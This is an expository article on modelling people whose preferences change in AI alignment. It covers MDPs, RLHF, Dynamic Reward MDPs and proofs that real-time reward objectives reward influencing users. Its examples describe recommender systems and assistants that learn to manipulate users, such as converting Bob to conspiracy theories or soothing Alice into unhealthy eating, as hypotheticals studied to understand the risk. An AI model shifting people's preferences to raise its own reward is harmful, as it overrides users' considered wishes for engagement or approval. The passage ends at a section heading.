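# Modelling how people change in sequential decision models of AI alignment

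## Why a fixed reward function is not enough

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act on what people want. Researchers who study it formally usually represent a person's wants with a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each thing the system might do, and then look for the behaviour with the highest total. The rule normally stays the same, but people's tastes, beliefs and habits change over months of using a system, sometimes partly because of the system. A small number of researchers have dropped the assumption that people stay the same and worked out the consequences for both the mathematics and the training methods that companies already use.

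Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) introduce the problem with an example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. For health reasons, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells the assistant to disregard this and help her order fast food.

The assistant cannot obey both requests. The case for refusing is that Alice foresaw this moment and told the assistant what to do. The case for ordering is that the dinner is hers, and most people would resent a human helper who overrode their present wishes because of an old message. More data about Alice's tastes would not obviously settle the matter, because she meant what she said both times. So somebody has to decide whether her earlier or later preferences count, or how to combine them.

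Carroll and colleagues then suppose that developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and that soothing her worries about her health raises her satisfaction more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. By that measure, the best behaviour is to ignore her original request and support a routine of unhealthy eating. Alice ends up sincerely satisfied, but the Alice who made the original request might find this outcome horrifying and call it manipulation. This raises the further question of which kinds of influence on her are acceptable.

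People change their minds about food on their own, so the choice between earlier and later Alice would arise even for an assistant that had no effect on her. The question of influence arises only when a system's actions affect the judgement that will later score those actions. This influence also makes the problem harder than combining the wishes of several different people. A careless answer about which Alice counts can make the influence worse, because if only the later Alice's judgement counts, changing Alice may be the easiest way to get a good score.

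### Decisions with a constant reward

Researchers usually describe these problems as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step choice. An MDP has four parts, ⟨S, A, T, R⟩. S is the set of states the world can be in, and A is the set of actions the system can take. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action.

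A policy, written π, is a rule that says which action the system takes in each situation. The horizon, H, is the number of future steps whose reward the system takes into account. Solving the MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards:

E_π [ R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H) ]

Suppose an assistant arranges Alice's dinner tonight and tomorrow, and her fridge is empty. A takeaway gives a reward of 2 and leaves the fridge empty. Ordering groceries gives a reward of 0 tonight. With probability 0.8, the groceries arrive in time for a home-cooked meal tomorrow, which gives a reward of 5. Otherwise, Alice has a takeaway tomorrow.

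Takeaway on both evenings: 2 + 2 = 4
Groceries first: 0 + (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2) = 4.4

The groceries score higher over a horizon of two evenings, but the takeaway scores higher over one evening, 2 to 0. Alice's tastes are the same in both calculations, which differ only in how far ahead the system looks.

All of those numbers come from a single reward function R. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates the standard setup with a thermostat that earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within 2 degrees of 70°F. The heater changes the room but not the target, whereas Alice's target changes. The same burger on the same evening might be worth −5 to the Alice who asked for refusals and +5 to the Alice who is now asking for fast food. If the state describes only the world outside her, R can assign the burger only one of these values.

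Often the system cannot see the whole state either. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) handles this by adding a set of observations and a probability of each observation in each state. The system then acts on what it has observed so far, which it can summarise as a belief, a probability for every possible state. Suppose the assistant puts the chance that Alice skipped lunch at 0.3, and that she writes curt messages 60% of the time when she has skipped lunch and 20% of the time otherwise. After a curt message, the chance that she skipped lunch rises to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.14), or about 0.56. Preferences can be hidden in the same way, but a hidden preference may still be constant, so the assistant's estimate of it can change a great deal even when the preference itself does not.

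### Learning the reward from comparisons

Nobody knows how to write down R for "a helpful answer". Reward modelling avoids this problem by learning a reward function from human feedback and training a system to maximise it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual form of reward modelling for language models. The modern version of RLHF dates from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which used Atari games and simulated robots.

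Their procedure is a loop. The current policy acts, and the software selects pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long. A person watches each pair and says which clip is better, that they are equally good, or that they can't be compared. A neural network, the reward model r̂, is trained on all the comparisons collected so far to predict these choices. Meanwhile, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more of the reward that r̂ predicts, and the new behaviour supplies new clips. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison on average. About an hour of human judgement was enough to train a backflip, a movement for which no reward function was available.

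To get from choices to rewards, the method needs an assumption about how people choose. Let r₁ and r₂ be the total predicted rewards of the two clips. Then

P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

If the totals are 3 and 2, the person picks clip 1 with probability 0.73. If they are 5 and 2, the probability is 0.95, and if they are equal, it is 0.5. The probability depends only on the gap between the totals, so adding 100 to both doesn't change it. In chess, the gap between two players' Elo ratings likewise gives the chance that one beats the other.

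Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model. Alignment researchers more often say that the person is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they choose better options with exponentially higher probability. Many papers multiply the rewards by a constant β, which sets how reliable the person is. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the better option. Christiano and colleagues instead assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 0.73 above to 0.71 and keeps every prediction below 0.95, however large the difference in reward. People depart from the formula in more systematic ways than answering at random, but it remains the standard starting point.

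The reward model r̂ is fitted to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a loss of −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the option the person picked. If the model gave the chosen clip a probability of 0.73, the loss is 0.31. If the person had picked the other clip, the loss would be 1.31, and training would adjust the scores to reduce it.

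Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method at OpenAI to GPT-3, a large language model. They hired 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers that the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked alternative answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on these rankings. Finally, the researchers used a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO to train the language model to score well with the reward model on 31,000 prompts, without human labels. The contractors preferred the largest resulting model to the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time. Lambert describes how, by 2026, developers had added many other steps to these, including reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

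### Where the procedure holds the person still

RLHF assumes that preferences are "sufficiently stable and homogeneous" for a single global objective (*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, 2026). Homogeneity concerns differences between people, but Alice's case casts doubt on whether one person's preferences are stable over time. RLHF relies on that stability in several places.

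A reward model fitted to pooled comparisons can misdescribe a person whose preferences have changed. Suppose Alice prefers salad to a burger in ten comparisons in January and the burger to salad in ten comparisons in June. The best fit to all twenty gives both foods the same score and predicts that she will choose each half the time. If fifteen comparisons favour salad and five favour the burger, the best fit scores salad about 1.1 higher, and the natural reading is that Alice likes salad and errs a quarter of the time. Neither result describes her in either month. The formula can explain disagreement between one person's answers only as random error, so it treats a change of mind as noise. Christiano and colleagues expected the estimated reward r̂ to change during training and chose algorithms that tolerate this, but they meant changes in the estimate as more comparisons arrived, not changes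 in the person's preferences.

Some evidence suggests that standards can move even while a person is giving feedback. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that people who watch an agent learn will at first reward it for trying and later expect results. In two of three games, the study found no clear relation between similar stretches of behaviour and the numerical scores that evaluators gave them. The pattern was weaker in the third, a bowling game. Either a rising standard or carelessness would produce this kind of scatter, so the result is suggestive at best.

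It also matters when people give their judgements. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) points out that RLHF collects quick judgements at the time of the interaction, before anyone has followed the advice or lived with its consequences. Alice's rating of a soothing message on the evening it arrives is poor evidence of what she will think of it a year later. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) raises a related worry that a model trained on a person's moral judgements from a single session may fail to predict what the same person decides later.

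The usual mathematical formulation for language models goes further and leaves out future states entirely. Lambert notes that developers typically draw each prompt from a dataset, and the episode ends after the model writes one answer. The answer doesn't affect the next prompt, and the horizon is often a single step. An MDP would represent an effect on the user in its transition function T, but this setup has no transitions. Training on whole conversations can restore some of them. A deployed chatbot can still affect its users even if the formulation leaves that effect out.

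Developers can collect fresh comparisons, and Ouyang and colleagues say that the ranking and reinforcement learning steps can be repeated indefinitely. This would capture changes in the contractors, most of whom will not use the system. If an assistant is instead trained on its user Alice's own ratings, fresh comparisons will reflect her current opinion, including any influence the assistant has had on it.

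How much it matters that people change depends on the task. A person's idea of a good backflip is unlikely to change much in an hour, and watching one does little to alter it. For short tasks that barely affect the preferences of the person judging them, a fixed reward function is probably a fair approximation, and it conveniently gives the system a well-defined goal.

A defender of the constant reward function could also say that Alice never really changed. On this view, she has one true reward function that takes her health and her cravings into account, and the fast-food order is either what that function recommends or a lapse. Carroll and colleagues doubt that such a function exists, and argue that it could not be recovered even if it did. They use "reward function" to mean whatever the best available learning technique would return if applied to a person today. The technique would almost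 certainly return different results for the same person 80 years apart. To recover a single true function from those results, it would need a correct account of every bias and passing mood in the person's feedback, and earlier work has shown that learning human biases from behaviour is impossible in general. Otherwise, the person would have to give feedback free of those distortions, which would require them to be close to all-knowing and perfectly calm.

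The argument seems strong as a practical matter, though it doesn't settle the philosophical question of whether Alice has a true reward function. Even someone who believes she does has to train the assistant on what she says in January and in June. Carroll and colleagues therefore propose a model they call a Dynamic Reward MDP, which keeps a separate reward function for each version of her.

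## How a changing person is written into the decision model

A Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP) adds a changing person to the ordinary MDP. Carroll and colleagues define it by five parts:

⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S and A are the states of the world and the system's actions, as before. Θ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in. A cognitive state, written θ, is whatever inside the person affects how they evaluate the system's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Carroll and colleagues avoid the word "preferences" because methods that learn rewards from behaviour don't separate preferences from the other things that influence behaviour. Such a method may infer from people's clicks that they want clickbait, or from a weak chess player's moves that the player is trying to lose.

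The transition function now describes the world and the person together. T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a, taken when the world is in state s and the person is in cognitive state θ, leads to s′ and θ′. Suppose the assistant orders groceries for Alice, and they arrive in time with probability 0.8. If they do, she cooks dinner, which gives her a 10% chance of coming to enjoy cooking. Otherwise she has a takeaway. If nothing else changes her tastes that evening, T assigns a probability of 0.08 to a cooked dinner and a changed Alice, 0.72 to a cooked dinner and the same Alice, and 0.2 to a takeaway and the same Alice. Separate probabilities for the dinner and for Alice would not show that her tastes change only if she cooks.

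The model replaces the single reward function R with a family of reward functions, one for each cognitive state. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the reward the person would assign to a step if they were in cognitive state θ. The two versions of Alice can therefore give the same burger different scores, −5 and +5. Each function covers every possible step, including steps that happen while the person is in another cognitive state, so the earlier Alice's function also scores a burger that the later Alice eats. An ordinary MDP is the special case in which Θ has only one member.

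### Two versions of Bob

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. Bob has two cognitive states: θ_natural, his original outlook, and θ_influenced, in which he is a conspiracy theorist. He starts in θ_natural. Showing him conspiracy theories puts him in θ_influenced for the next step, and doing nothing puts him in θ_natural, whichever state he was in before. The world outside Bob has only one state, so it does not affect the rewards.

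| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Reward according to natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Reward according to influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |
| Bob's next cognitive state | θ_natural | θ_influenced |

To find the best policy according to one version of Bob, let that version score every step, even the steps at which Bob is in the other state. In symbols, a policy is optimal with respect to θ if it maximises

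E_π [ R_θ(s₀, a₀, s₁) + … + R_θ(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H) ]

The same θ appears in every term, and no policy is optimal for both natural Bob and influenced Bob. Natural Bob's reward at every step is 10 for inaction and −100 for conspiracy theories, so the best policy for him never shows them, even if he has become a believer. Influenced Bob's reward is 100 for conspiracy theories and −100 for inaction, so the best policy for him always shows them, even if he has stopped believing.

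Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous when no single policy is optimal with respect to every cognitive state:

there is no π such that, for all θ ∈ Θ, π ∈ argmax_π′ E_π′ [ Σ_t R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ]

Here argmax means the set of policies with the highest value. Different scores alone don't make a problem ambiguous. If influenced Bob gave inaction a score of 150, he and natural Bob would still score both actions differently, but natural Bob and influenced Bob would both prefer inaction, so the system's choice would be obvious.

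The ambiguity therefore depends on the numbers, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge. They defend theirs as numbers that a person might plausibly report if asked. Someone with strong views against conspiracy theorists might well say that he never wants to see such material, perhaps especially if he had become one himself. It is less clear why a believer would give being left alone a score of −100, but the ambiguity would remain with any score below 100 in that cell.

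When the versions disagree, somebody has to decide how their scores count. In a DR-MDP this decision takes the form of an alignment objective, U(ξ), a rule that gives a number to a whole trajectory. The trajectory lists what happened at each step, to the world and to the person:

ξ = { (s_t, θ_t, a_t, s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1}) } for t = 0, …, H − 1

The best policy is then the one with the highest expected score, π* ∈ argmax_π E_{ξ∼π}[U(ξ)].

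Suppose Bob starts a step natural, the system shows him a conspiracy theory, and he ends the step influenced. The Bob at the start scores this step −100, and the Bob at the end scores it 100. Averaging their scores as a compromise favours converting him, because showing the conspiracy theory gets 0 and doing nothing gets −45. Influenced Bob has more effect on the average because his scores for the two actions are 200 points apart, while natural Bob's are only 110 apart. It also isn't obvious that numbers reported by two versions of a person belong on the same scale.

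### Influence as a departure from inaction

To say that a system influenced Bob, we need an account of how he would have developed without it. For this, Carroll and colleagues use the inaction policy, π_noop, under which the system does nothing at every step ("noop" is short for "no operation"). Let ξ^θ = (θ₀, …, θ_{H−1}) be the sequence of the person's cognitive states.

Natural reward evolution: the distribution P(ξ^θ | π_noop)
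Policy π influences the person: P(ξ^θ | π) ≠ P(ξ^θ | π_noop)
Objective U has an influence incentive: P(ξ^θ | π*) ≠ P(ξ^θ | π_noop) for every policy π* that is optimal under U

People can change a lot under the inaction policy. Suppose Alice, left to herself, has a 30% chance of going back to fast food by June, and the assistant raises this to 60%. By this definition the assistant influences her, even though nobody could say whether it caused a particular relapse. It would also influence her by bringing a change forward a few months or by preventing one. Bob's case is simpler. He stays natural throughout under inaction, so any policy that shows him a conspiracy theory before the last step influences him. The sequence stops at θ_{H−1}, so the definition misses a conversion caused by the last action, which seems to be a quirk of the notation.

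U creates an influence incentive only if every optimal policy changes the person. If two policies are tied for optimal and only one changes the person, there is no influence incentive, although training might still produce that policy.

The test is also broad, because it covers side effects. Carroll and colleagues imagine an objective that rewards only randomness. The best policy under it ignores the person, but if random actions alter how the person develops, the objective still has an influence incentive. Other researchers have used narrower definitions, based on causal diagrams, that would class this influence as an accident. The broad definition is probably more useful for predicting what will happen to Alice. It requires neither intention nor harm, so a maths tutor that succeeds in changing how its pupils think about maths could count as influencing them.

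The baseline is a weaker part of the scheme, because a social media feed has to show something, and even an empty feed would affect its users. Studies have compared feeds with posts in reverse chronological order, with random recommendations and with having no platform at all, and each comparison can give a different measure of influence. In an example about clickbait, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction, but concede that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

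### Adding the person to the state

An MDP's state should contain everything that matters for the decision, so one can model a changing person by including their cognitive state θ in it. The state becomes ṡ = (s, θ), and a single reward function R(ṡ, a, ṡ′) gives different rewards for different cognitive states. Computer scientists call an MDP with several variables in its state a factored MDP. Its reward function never changes, and all the usual methods apply.

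This function is hard to write down for Bob because on the step that converts him, ṡ contains θ_natural and ṡ′ contains θ_influenced. R has to return one number, but the table has two, −100 for natural Bob and 100 for influenced Bob. The simplest convention is to use the cognitive state at the start of the step, which gives −100. But this convention is already an alignment objective, one that judges each moment by the person as they are then, and Carroll and colleagues consider most of the alternatives better at avoiding unwanted influence. It also ignores natural Bob's opinion of everything that happens after his conversion, so every further conspiracy theory counts as 100 instead of the −100 he would give it. Many people would want their present objections to a life of manipulation to count, even if they would be content living it.

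A designer who rejects that convention has to pick another, which again means deciding whose scores to use. The objection is right that θ can go into the state, but putting it there doesn't settle that question. A DR-MDP's advantage is mainly notational. It lets designers write down what a version of Bob thinks of steps at which that version is absent, which they need in order to compare objectives.

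Treating the versions of Bob as separate goals in a multi-objective MDP raises a similar problem. Designers use these models to trade off goals like speed and cost, and choosing the weights is still a value judgement. They also usually have no reason to track which goal belongs to which step, but with Bob this matters because the system's actions affect which versions of him come to exist.

Once somebody has chosen U, an ordinary MDP is enough. Carroll and colleagues prove that for any DR-MDP and any U(ξ), there is an ordinary MDP with exactly the same optimal policies. They build it as follows:

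1. Each new state is the whole history so far, ṡ_t = (s₀, θ₀, a₀, …, s_t, θ_t).
2. Each transition adds the latest action and its results to the history, with the same probabilities as in the original T.
3. The reward is 0 until the end, when it equals U(ξ).

The final state contains everything that happened, so the final reward can depend on any part of that history. Each trajectory has the same total reward in both models, so each policy has the same expected total and the same policies are optimal.

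Including the full history in the state makes the set of states much larger. Bob's DR-MDP has one state of the world and two cognitive states. With two actions at each step, there are 1,024 possible histories after ten steps and more than a billion after thirty. Some objectives need far less information in the state. If Bob judges each moment as he is at that moment, the state needs only s and θ_t. If the initial Bob judges every moment, the state must also include θ₀. Carroll and colleagues leave open which objectives in general can do without the full history.

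The theorem takes U as an input, so it can't help anyone find U. The result is a valid MDP whether U uses natural Bob's scores throughout or influenced Bob's scores. The solution is to leave him alone in the first case and to show him conspiracy theories forever in the second.

Carroll and colleagues also argue that the numbers in a DR-MDP may not be enough to determine the right U. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to work out or do nothing. A nudge leaves her energised, and inaction leaves her tired. Tired Diana gives 10 to inaction and −100 to a nudge. Energised Diana gives −100 to inaction and 100 to a nudge, and wants nudges even for times when she is tired. Apart from the names, this table is the same as Bob's. Yet someone might reasonably side with natural Bob and with energised Diana. Any general rule that looks only at the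 mathematical structure must treat both cases alike, so it will get one of them wrong by that person's standards.

One could object that the model is incomplete, and that whatever makes exercise different from indoctrination should appear in the states or the rewards. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on this incompleteness, but they doubt that anyone could elicit all the relevant information in practice. A designer could mark some changes as legitimate, but would then be making the judgement that the mathematics was meant to supply. This is easy enough to do by hand for Bob and Diana, but much harder for a social media feed that may affect the same person's hobbies, travel plans and politics. The argument is less persuasive to anyone who thinks the trainer should leave Diana alone, since they can side with the initial version of the person in both cases.

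### When the cognitive state is hidden

Carroll and colleagues assume that the reward functions and transition probabilities are known, and their policies can depend on the person's current θ. A real system can't observe θ directly, so the DR-MDP becomes a kind of POMDP, and the system acts on its belief about θ.

Because θ can change, the system has to account for how its last action may have changed it, as well as for what it observes. Suppose that showing natural Bob a conspiracy theory converts him with probability 0.8 instead of 1. After showing him one, the system should assign probability 0.8 to his being a believer before it observes anything. If believers click on the next conspiracy video 90% of the time and other people 10% of the time, a click raises this probability to 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.02), or about 0.97. Under a method that assumed constant preferences, the click would count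 as evidence that Bob had always liked conspiracy theories. In the original example, hiding θ would make little difference because each action determines Bob's next state.

Robotics researchers have used a version in which only the person's state is hidden. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025), the robot can measure the physical state but has to infer the human's short-term and long-term states from what the human does. The robot's actions affect all three states. A robot could use such a model to keep a human driver safe and defensive. The robot looks for the policy with the highest expected reward, so no one has to decide whether an aggressive or a defensive driver should judge the change.

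Bob's case does raise the question of how to choose U, and hiding θ from the system doesn't remove it. The system then maximises the expected value of U over trajectories it can only partly observe. Influence incentives can also remain, because the system can learn that showing Bob conspiracy theories increases U on average without knowing which state he is in. Carroll and colleagues argue that their assumption of full knowledge strengthens their case, because if choosing U is hard even when the designer knows every reward function, better estimates won't settle the choice. Learning θ and its changes from data is a separate problem, and they note a lack of research on how to tell a change in the person's rewards from a change in the system's beliefs about those rewards.

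### Preferences, beliefs, skill and attention

Whether normative ambiguity arises depends on what changes in the person. Suppose Alice stops asking for salad because she learns her blood tests were wrong and she was never at risk. Her beliefs have changed, but she may care about her health as much as before. Carroll and colleagues think it would be strange to call this a change of reward function. They say much the same about someone who turns down breakfast because they have just eaten.

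A modeller could instead put beliefs into the state and keep the reward function fixed, but would still have to choose the objective U. If U scores steps by what Alice currently believes, the assistant may gain by deceiving her, so the designer might prefer to score them as she would if her beliefs were correct. The modeller would also need a learning method that can separate beliefs from preferences. Whatever the method fails to separate will show up as a change in reward, so Carroll and colleagues don't specify in advance what belongs in θ.

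Several other models have a changing person and a fixed standard of success. In *More Than Irrational* (2025), an AI assistant can see the environment and the person's actions but not the person's beliefs or cognitive limits. It can do nothing, suggest an action or give a memory hint, and its help changes what the person believes and does. *When not to help* (2025) represents a person's level of engagement as θ. The system decides when to offer advice, and its reward depends only on whether the person's decision is correct. *Mind the Prompt* (2026) describes COMPASS, a system that explains plans to users and treats their attention, understanding or mental workload as a hidden variable with levels such as low, medium or high.

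A person's skill can also change. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how to infer a reward function from someone who is still learning to pursue it. The usual methods assume that people already act almost as well as possible, so they can interpret a beginner's errors as preferences. For example, they might infer that a chess player who loses through inexperience wants to lose.

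Adding the person to the state works well when the same reward function applies however the person changes. A distracted Bob and an attentive Bob may need different help, but they would agree on the best policy. Modelling is harder when nobody knows whether the reward function itself has changed. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, two groups of participants made more predictable decisions in later sessions and relied on fewer features of each case. They may have been working out what they valued, which would make their later answers better training data for an AI system, or they may have stopped considering all the information, which would make their earlier answers better.

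One response is to measure the parts of a person separately. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) represents the person before each episode of AI use as a list of components, with a rule for how episodes and elapsed time change them. Each study should include only the components it can justify and measure, and the list isn't meant to cover the whole mind. The framework separates the result of a task from the person's state afterwards. For example, a student might hand in an excellent essay but be less able to write the next one. Such measurements could show which parts of a person have changed, but a designer would still have to decide which changes alter the standard for judging the system.

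### What the model leaves out

The reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) takes the world before and after a step as inputs, but not the person before and after it. Natural Bob can give a low score to being shown conspiracy theories, but not to becoming a conspiracy theorist. He also can't ask the system to avoid converting him but to humour him if he has already converted. Alice might be happy to lose interest in salad on her own but hate the idea of an assistant talking her out of it. Philosophers and economists call such preferences about one's own preferences meta-preferences. A DR-MDP can express them only indirectly, through the rewards for actions that happen to cause the change.

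The alignment objective, U, is more flexible. A trajectory records every change in θ, so a designer could subtract 1,000 from U whenever Bob is converted. But this penalty would reflect the designer's view of the conversion, which could differ from Bob's. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting the reward functions evaluate transitions between cognitive states. Including enough information in s to reveal θ would have a similar effect.

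Adding a reward for the change itself seems worthwhile. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that defining alignment only as satisfying expressed preferences can't distinguish systems that respect people's agency from systems that win approval by changing what people want. The added reward would give designers a basis for telling them apart. It might not resolve Bob's case, though, because influenced Bob could be glad of his conversion and give it a high score. The two versions of Bob would then disagree about the conversion as well as about the conspiracy theories.

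The model also considers only cognitive states that the person could reach. A state θ is reachable if some policy gives it a positive probability at some time, P(θ_t = θ | π) > 0. This rules out the perfectly informed and impartial version of Bob whom some philosophers would like to consult. Including him wouldn't by itself remove the ambiguity, because he would be one more version of Bob whose agreement the definition requires.

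Under this restriction, the system's persuasiveness can, oddly, affect whether a problem is normatively ambiguous. If conspiracy theories merely annoyed Bob and never converted him, θ_natural would be the only reachable state, and the system should plainly leave him alone. If the system then acquired more persuasive material, θ_influenced would become reachable and the problem would become normatively ambiguous, even though natural Bob's wishes had not changed.

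## Judging each moment by the person as they are then

One candidate for the alignment objective lets whoever is living through a moment judge it. Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time reward objective:

U_RT(ξ) = Σ_t R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), for t = 0, …, H − 1

Here θ_t is the person's cognitive state at step t, so each version of the person scores only the steps when it exists. If Alice wants salad in January and a burger in June, a salad in January and a burger in June both score well.

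One advantage of this objective is that it judges June's dinner by the views of Alice as she is in June, when she eats it and enjoys or regrets it. An assistant that kept enforcing her January opinions would hold her to views she may have had good reasons to drop. The objective can also account for delayed effects. If tonight's burger would make Alice ill tomorrow, tomorrow's Alice will give tomorrow a low score, and an assistant with a long enough horizon will take this into account. The objective counts the judgement of every version of Alice who actually exists, and nobody has to decide which of them is the real one.

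One drawback is that people can't bind their future selves. Alice's request to refuse unhealthy food no longer counts in June, once she has changed her mind. Yet people often want such requests, which economists call precommitments, to hold. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, gave himself as an example. He chose to receive his annual salary over twelve months instead of nine, although taking it sooner would have earned him interest.

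### Clicks as judgements of the moment

Some recommender systems come close to using real-time reward, though probably not because anyone chose it as a theory of well-being. A recommender system selects the posts, videos or products a person sees. Developers often measure its success by engagement, such as clicks, and researchers have used reinforcement learning to raise engagement over long periods. *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Xia and colleagues, 2019) took this approach, as did *PrefRec* (2022), which replaced a hand-written reward with one learned from users' past behaviour.

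Each click comes from the user as they are when they click. The reward recorded for step t is therefore R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), even if the engineers leave out θ and write it as R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}). These rewards add up to U_RT, whether the engineers train the system on logs of past behaviour or on simulated users fitted to those logs. A chatbot would have much the same objective if its users rated every reply and its developers trained it to maximise the total rating over a conversation.

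The match relies on three idealised assumptions: a user's history reveals their current cognitive state, users in the same state change in the same ways, and training covers the kinds of users the system will meet. Carroll and colleagues think that without these assumptions the system would optimise an arbitrary mixture of judgements from different people and times, which would probably still reward influence. They acknowledge that most recommender systems in use in 2024 optimised only the next choice.

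With a longer horizon, a learning algorithm can exploit the way a user's tastes respond to the feed, even if nobody intends it to. If some change in taste leads to more clicks later, the actions that cause it earn more reward. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) predicts that such policies are bound to arise as recommender systems pursue long-term engagement. Its example is an online shop whose system learns to shift customers' preferences to increase sales, at the customers' expense, although nobody at the company wanted this.

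A defender of real-time reward could argue that these systems don't truly optimize it, because clicks are a poor record of what someone thinks. That argument doesn't apply to Bob's case, where the model takes his scores as given.

### Bob over thirty steps

Bob starts out natural, so the first conspiracy theory scores −100. It converts him, and every later one scores 100. If the system leaves him alone, every step scores 10. The real-time totals are:

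| Number of steps, H | System always does nothing | System always shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |
| 30 | 300 | 2,800 |

Over H steps, inaction gives 10H and constant influence gives −100 + 100(H − 1). Influence scores higher when 90H is more than 200, so from three steps onwards. Mixed strategies do no better. Waiting a step before converting Bob replaces a step worth 100 with a step worth 10, and letting him recover loses 100 points immediately and another 100 when he is converted again.

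Discounting future rewards doesn't help much. If the interaction has no fixed end and the designers multiply each reward by a factor γ for every step of delay, converting Bob is still optimal whenever γ is above 0.55. Designers who care about long-term engagement would choose a value much closer to 1.

In the 30-step case, natural Bob judges one step and influenced Bob judges the other 29. If the system had left Bob alone, natural Bob would have judged all 30. The objective is supposed to evaluate each step by Bob's preferences at the time, but the system's actions determine which version of Bob is present, and so how many steps each version judges.

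The influence can be much gentler than this. Carroll and colleagues imagine a robot helping a person play the cooking game Overcooked. At first the person likes delivering plates of soup and has no interest in putting onions into pots, but they come to like each job more by doing it. Their liking for onions is a number θ between 0 and 1. Apart from the game's own score, each onion gives them a reward of θ and each plate gives them 1 − θ. Every onion they deliver moves θ halfway towards 1.

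A dish needs three onions but only one plate, so each dish gives someone who prefers onions three chances to enjoy their work, compared with one for someone who prefers plates. A robot that maximises real-time reward therefore has a reason to block the plates until the person gives up and starts on the onions. From θ = 0, the first three onions give rewards of 0, 0.5 and 0.75, which already total 1.25, compared with 1 for a plate. The person ends up enjoying the game more, but the robot has in effect chosen which job they prefer.

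### Why long horizons favour changing the person

The loss from converting Bob happens once, while the gain continues for as long as the interaction does. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result about this pattern for a class of problems they call 2-reward DR-MDPs. The model must be finite and deterministic, so each action in a given state has only one possible outcome. The person has two possible cognitive states, θ₀ at the start and θ_Δ after the influence. They enter θ_Δ only if the system takes action a_Δ in world state s_Δ, which it can reach, and they can never return to θ₀.

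The theorem compares long-run averages. Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step if the system follows policy π forever, starting from state s and cognitive state θ:

r̄(π, s, θ) = lim_{h→∞} (1/h) U_RT(ξ_{0:h} | π, s₀ = s, θ₀ = θ)

Let s′_Δ be the state of the world just after the influence action, and let Π₀ be the set of policies that never change the person. Suppose that for some policy π and some ε > 0,

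r̄(π, s′_Δ, θ_Δ) − max_{π₀∈Π₀} r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₀) > ε

Then U_RT has an influence incentive for every large enough horizon H. If the changed person can give a higher average reward than the unchanged person ever could, every optimal policy changes the person when the horizon is long enough.

To prove this, Carroll and colleagues construct a policy that beats leaving the person alone. It takes the shortest route to s_Δ, performs the influence action and then follows π. The route may lose reward, but the loss is a fixed amount, so its effect on the average shrinks to zero as the horizon grows. The constructed policy therefore has the same long-run average as π has after the change, which is more than ε above the average of any policy in Π₀. (These averages exist because a fixed policy in a finite, deterministic model eventually repeats a cycle.) Over a long horizon of h steps, its lead in total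 reward is more than εh. Π₀ is finite, so beyond some horizon the constructed policy beats every policy in it, and none of them can be optimal.

If Bob's conversion were permanent, the theorem would apply to him for any ε below 90, because his average reward would be 100 with the conversion and 10 without it. A stronger objection from natural Bob would only increase the number of steps needed for converting him to yield more total reward. If he gave the first conspiracy theory −10,000 instead of −100, that number would rise from three to 113, which is still not many for a system that chooses one post at a time.

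In the original example, Bob returns to normal as soon as the system does nothing, so the theorem doesn't cover him and the case against real-time reward depends on the arithmetic in the table. Irreversibility can change which policy wins. Suppose each conversion wore off after one step, whatever the system showed him. Showing Bob conspiracy theories at every step would then score −100, 100, −100, 100 and so on, averaging 0, and leaving him alone would win at every horizon. If each conversion lasted two steps, the average would be about 33, and influence would win again over long horizons.

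The theorem's conditions, which Carroll and colleagues describe as weak, seem quite strong as a description of people, because people relapse and no post is certain to convert anyone. The same comparison would probably still determine the outcome in a more realistic model, as long as the averages included the losses from relapses and failed attempts. It would also favour some changes that most people welcome, such as a pupil coming to enjoy maths.

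### An action that both versions reject

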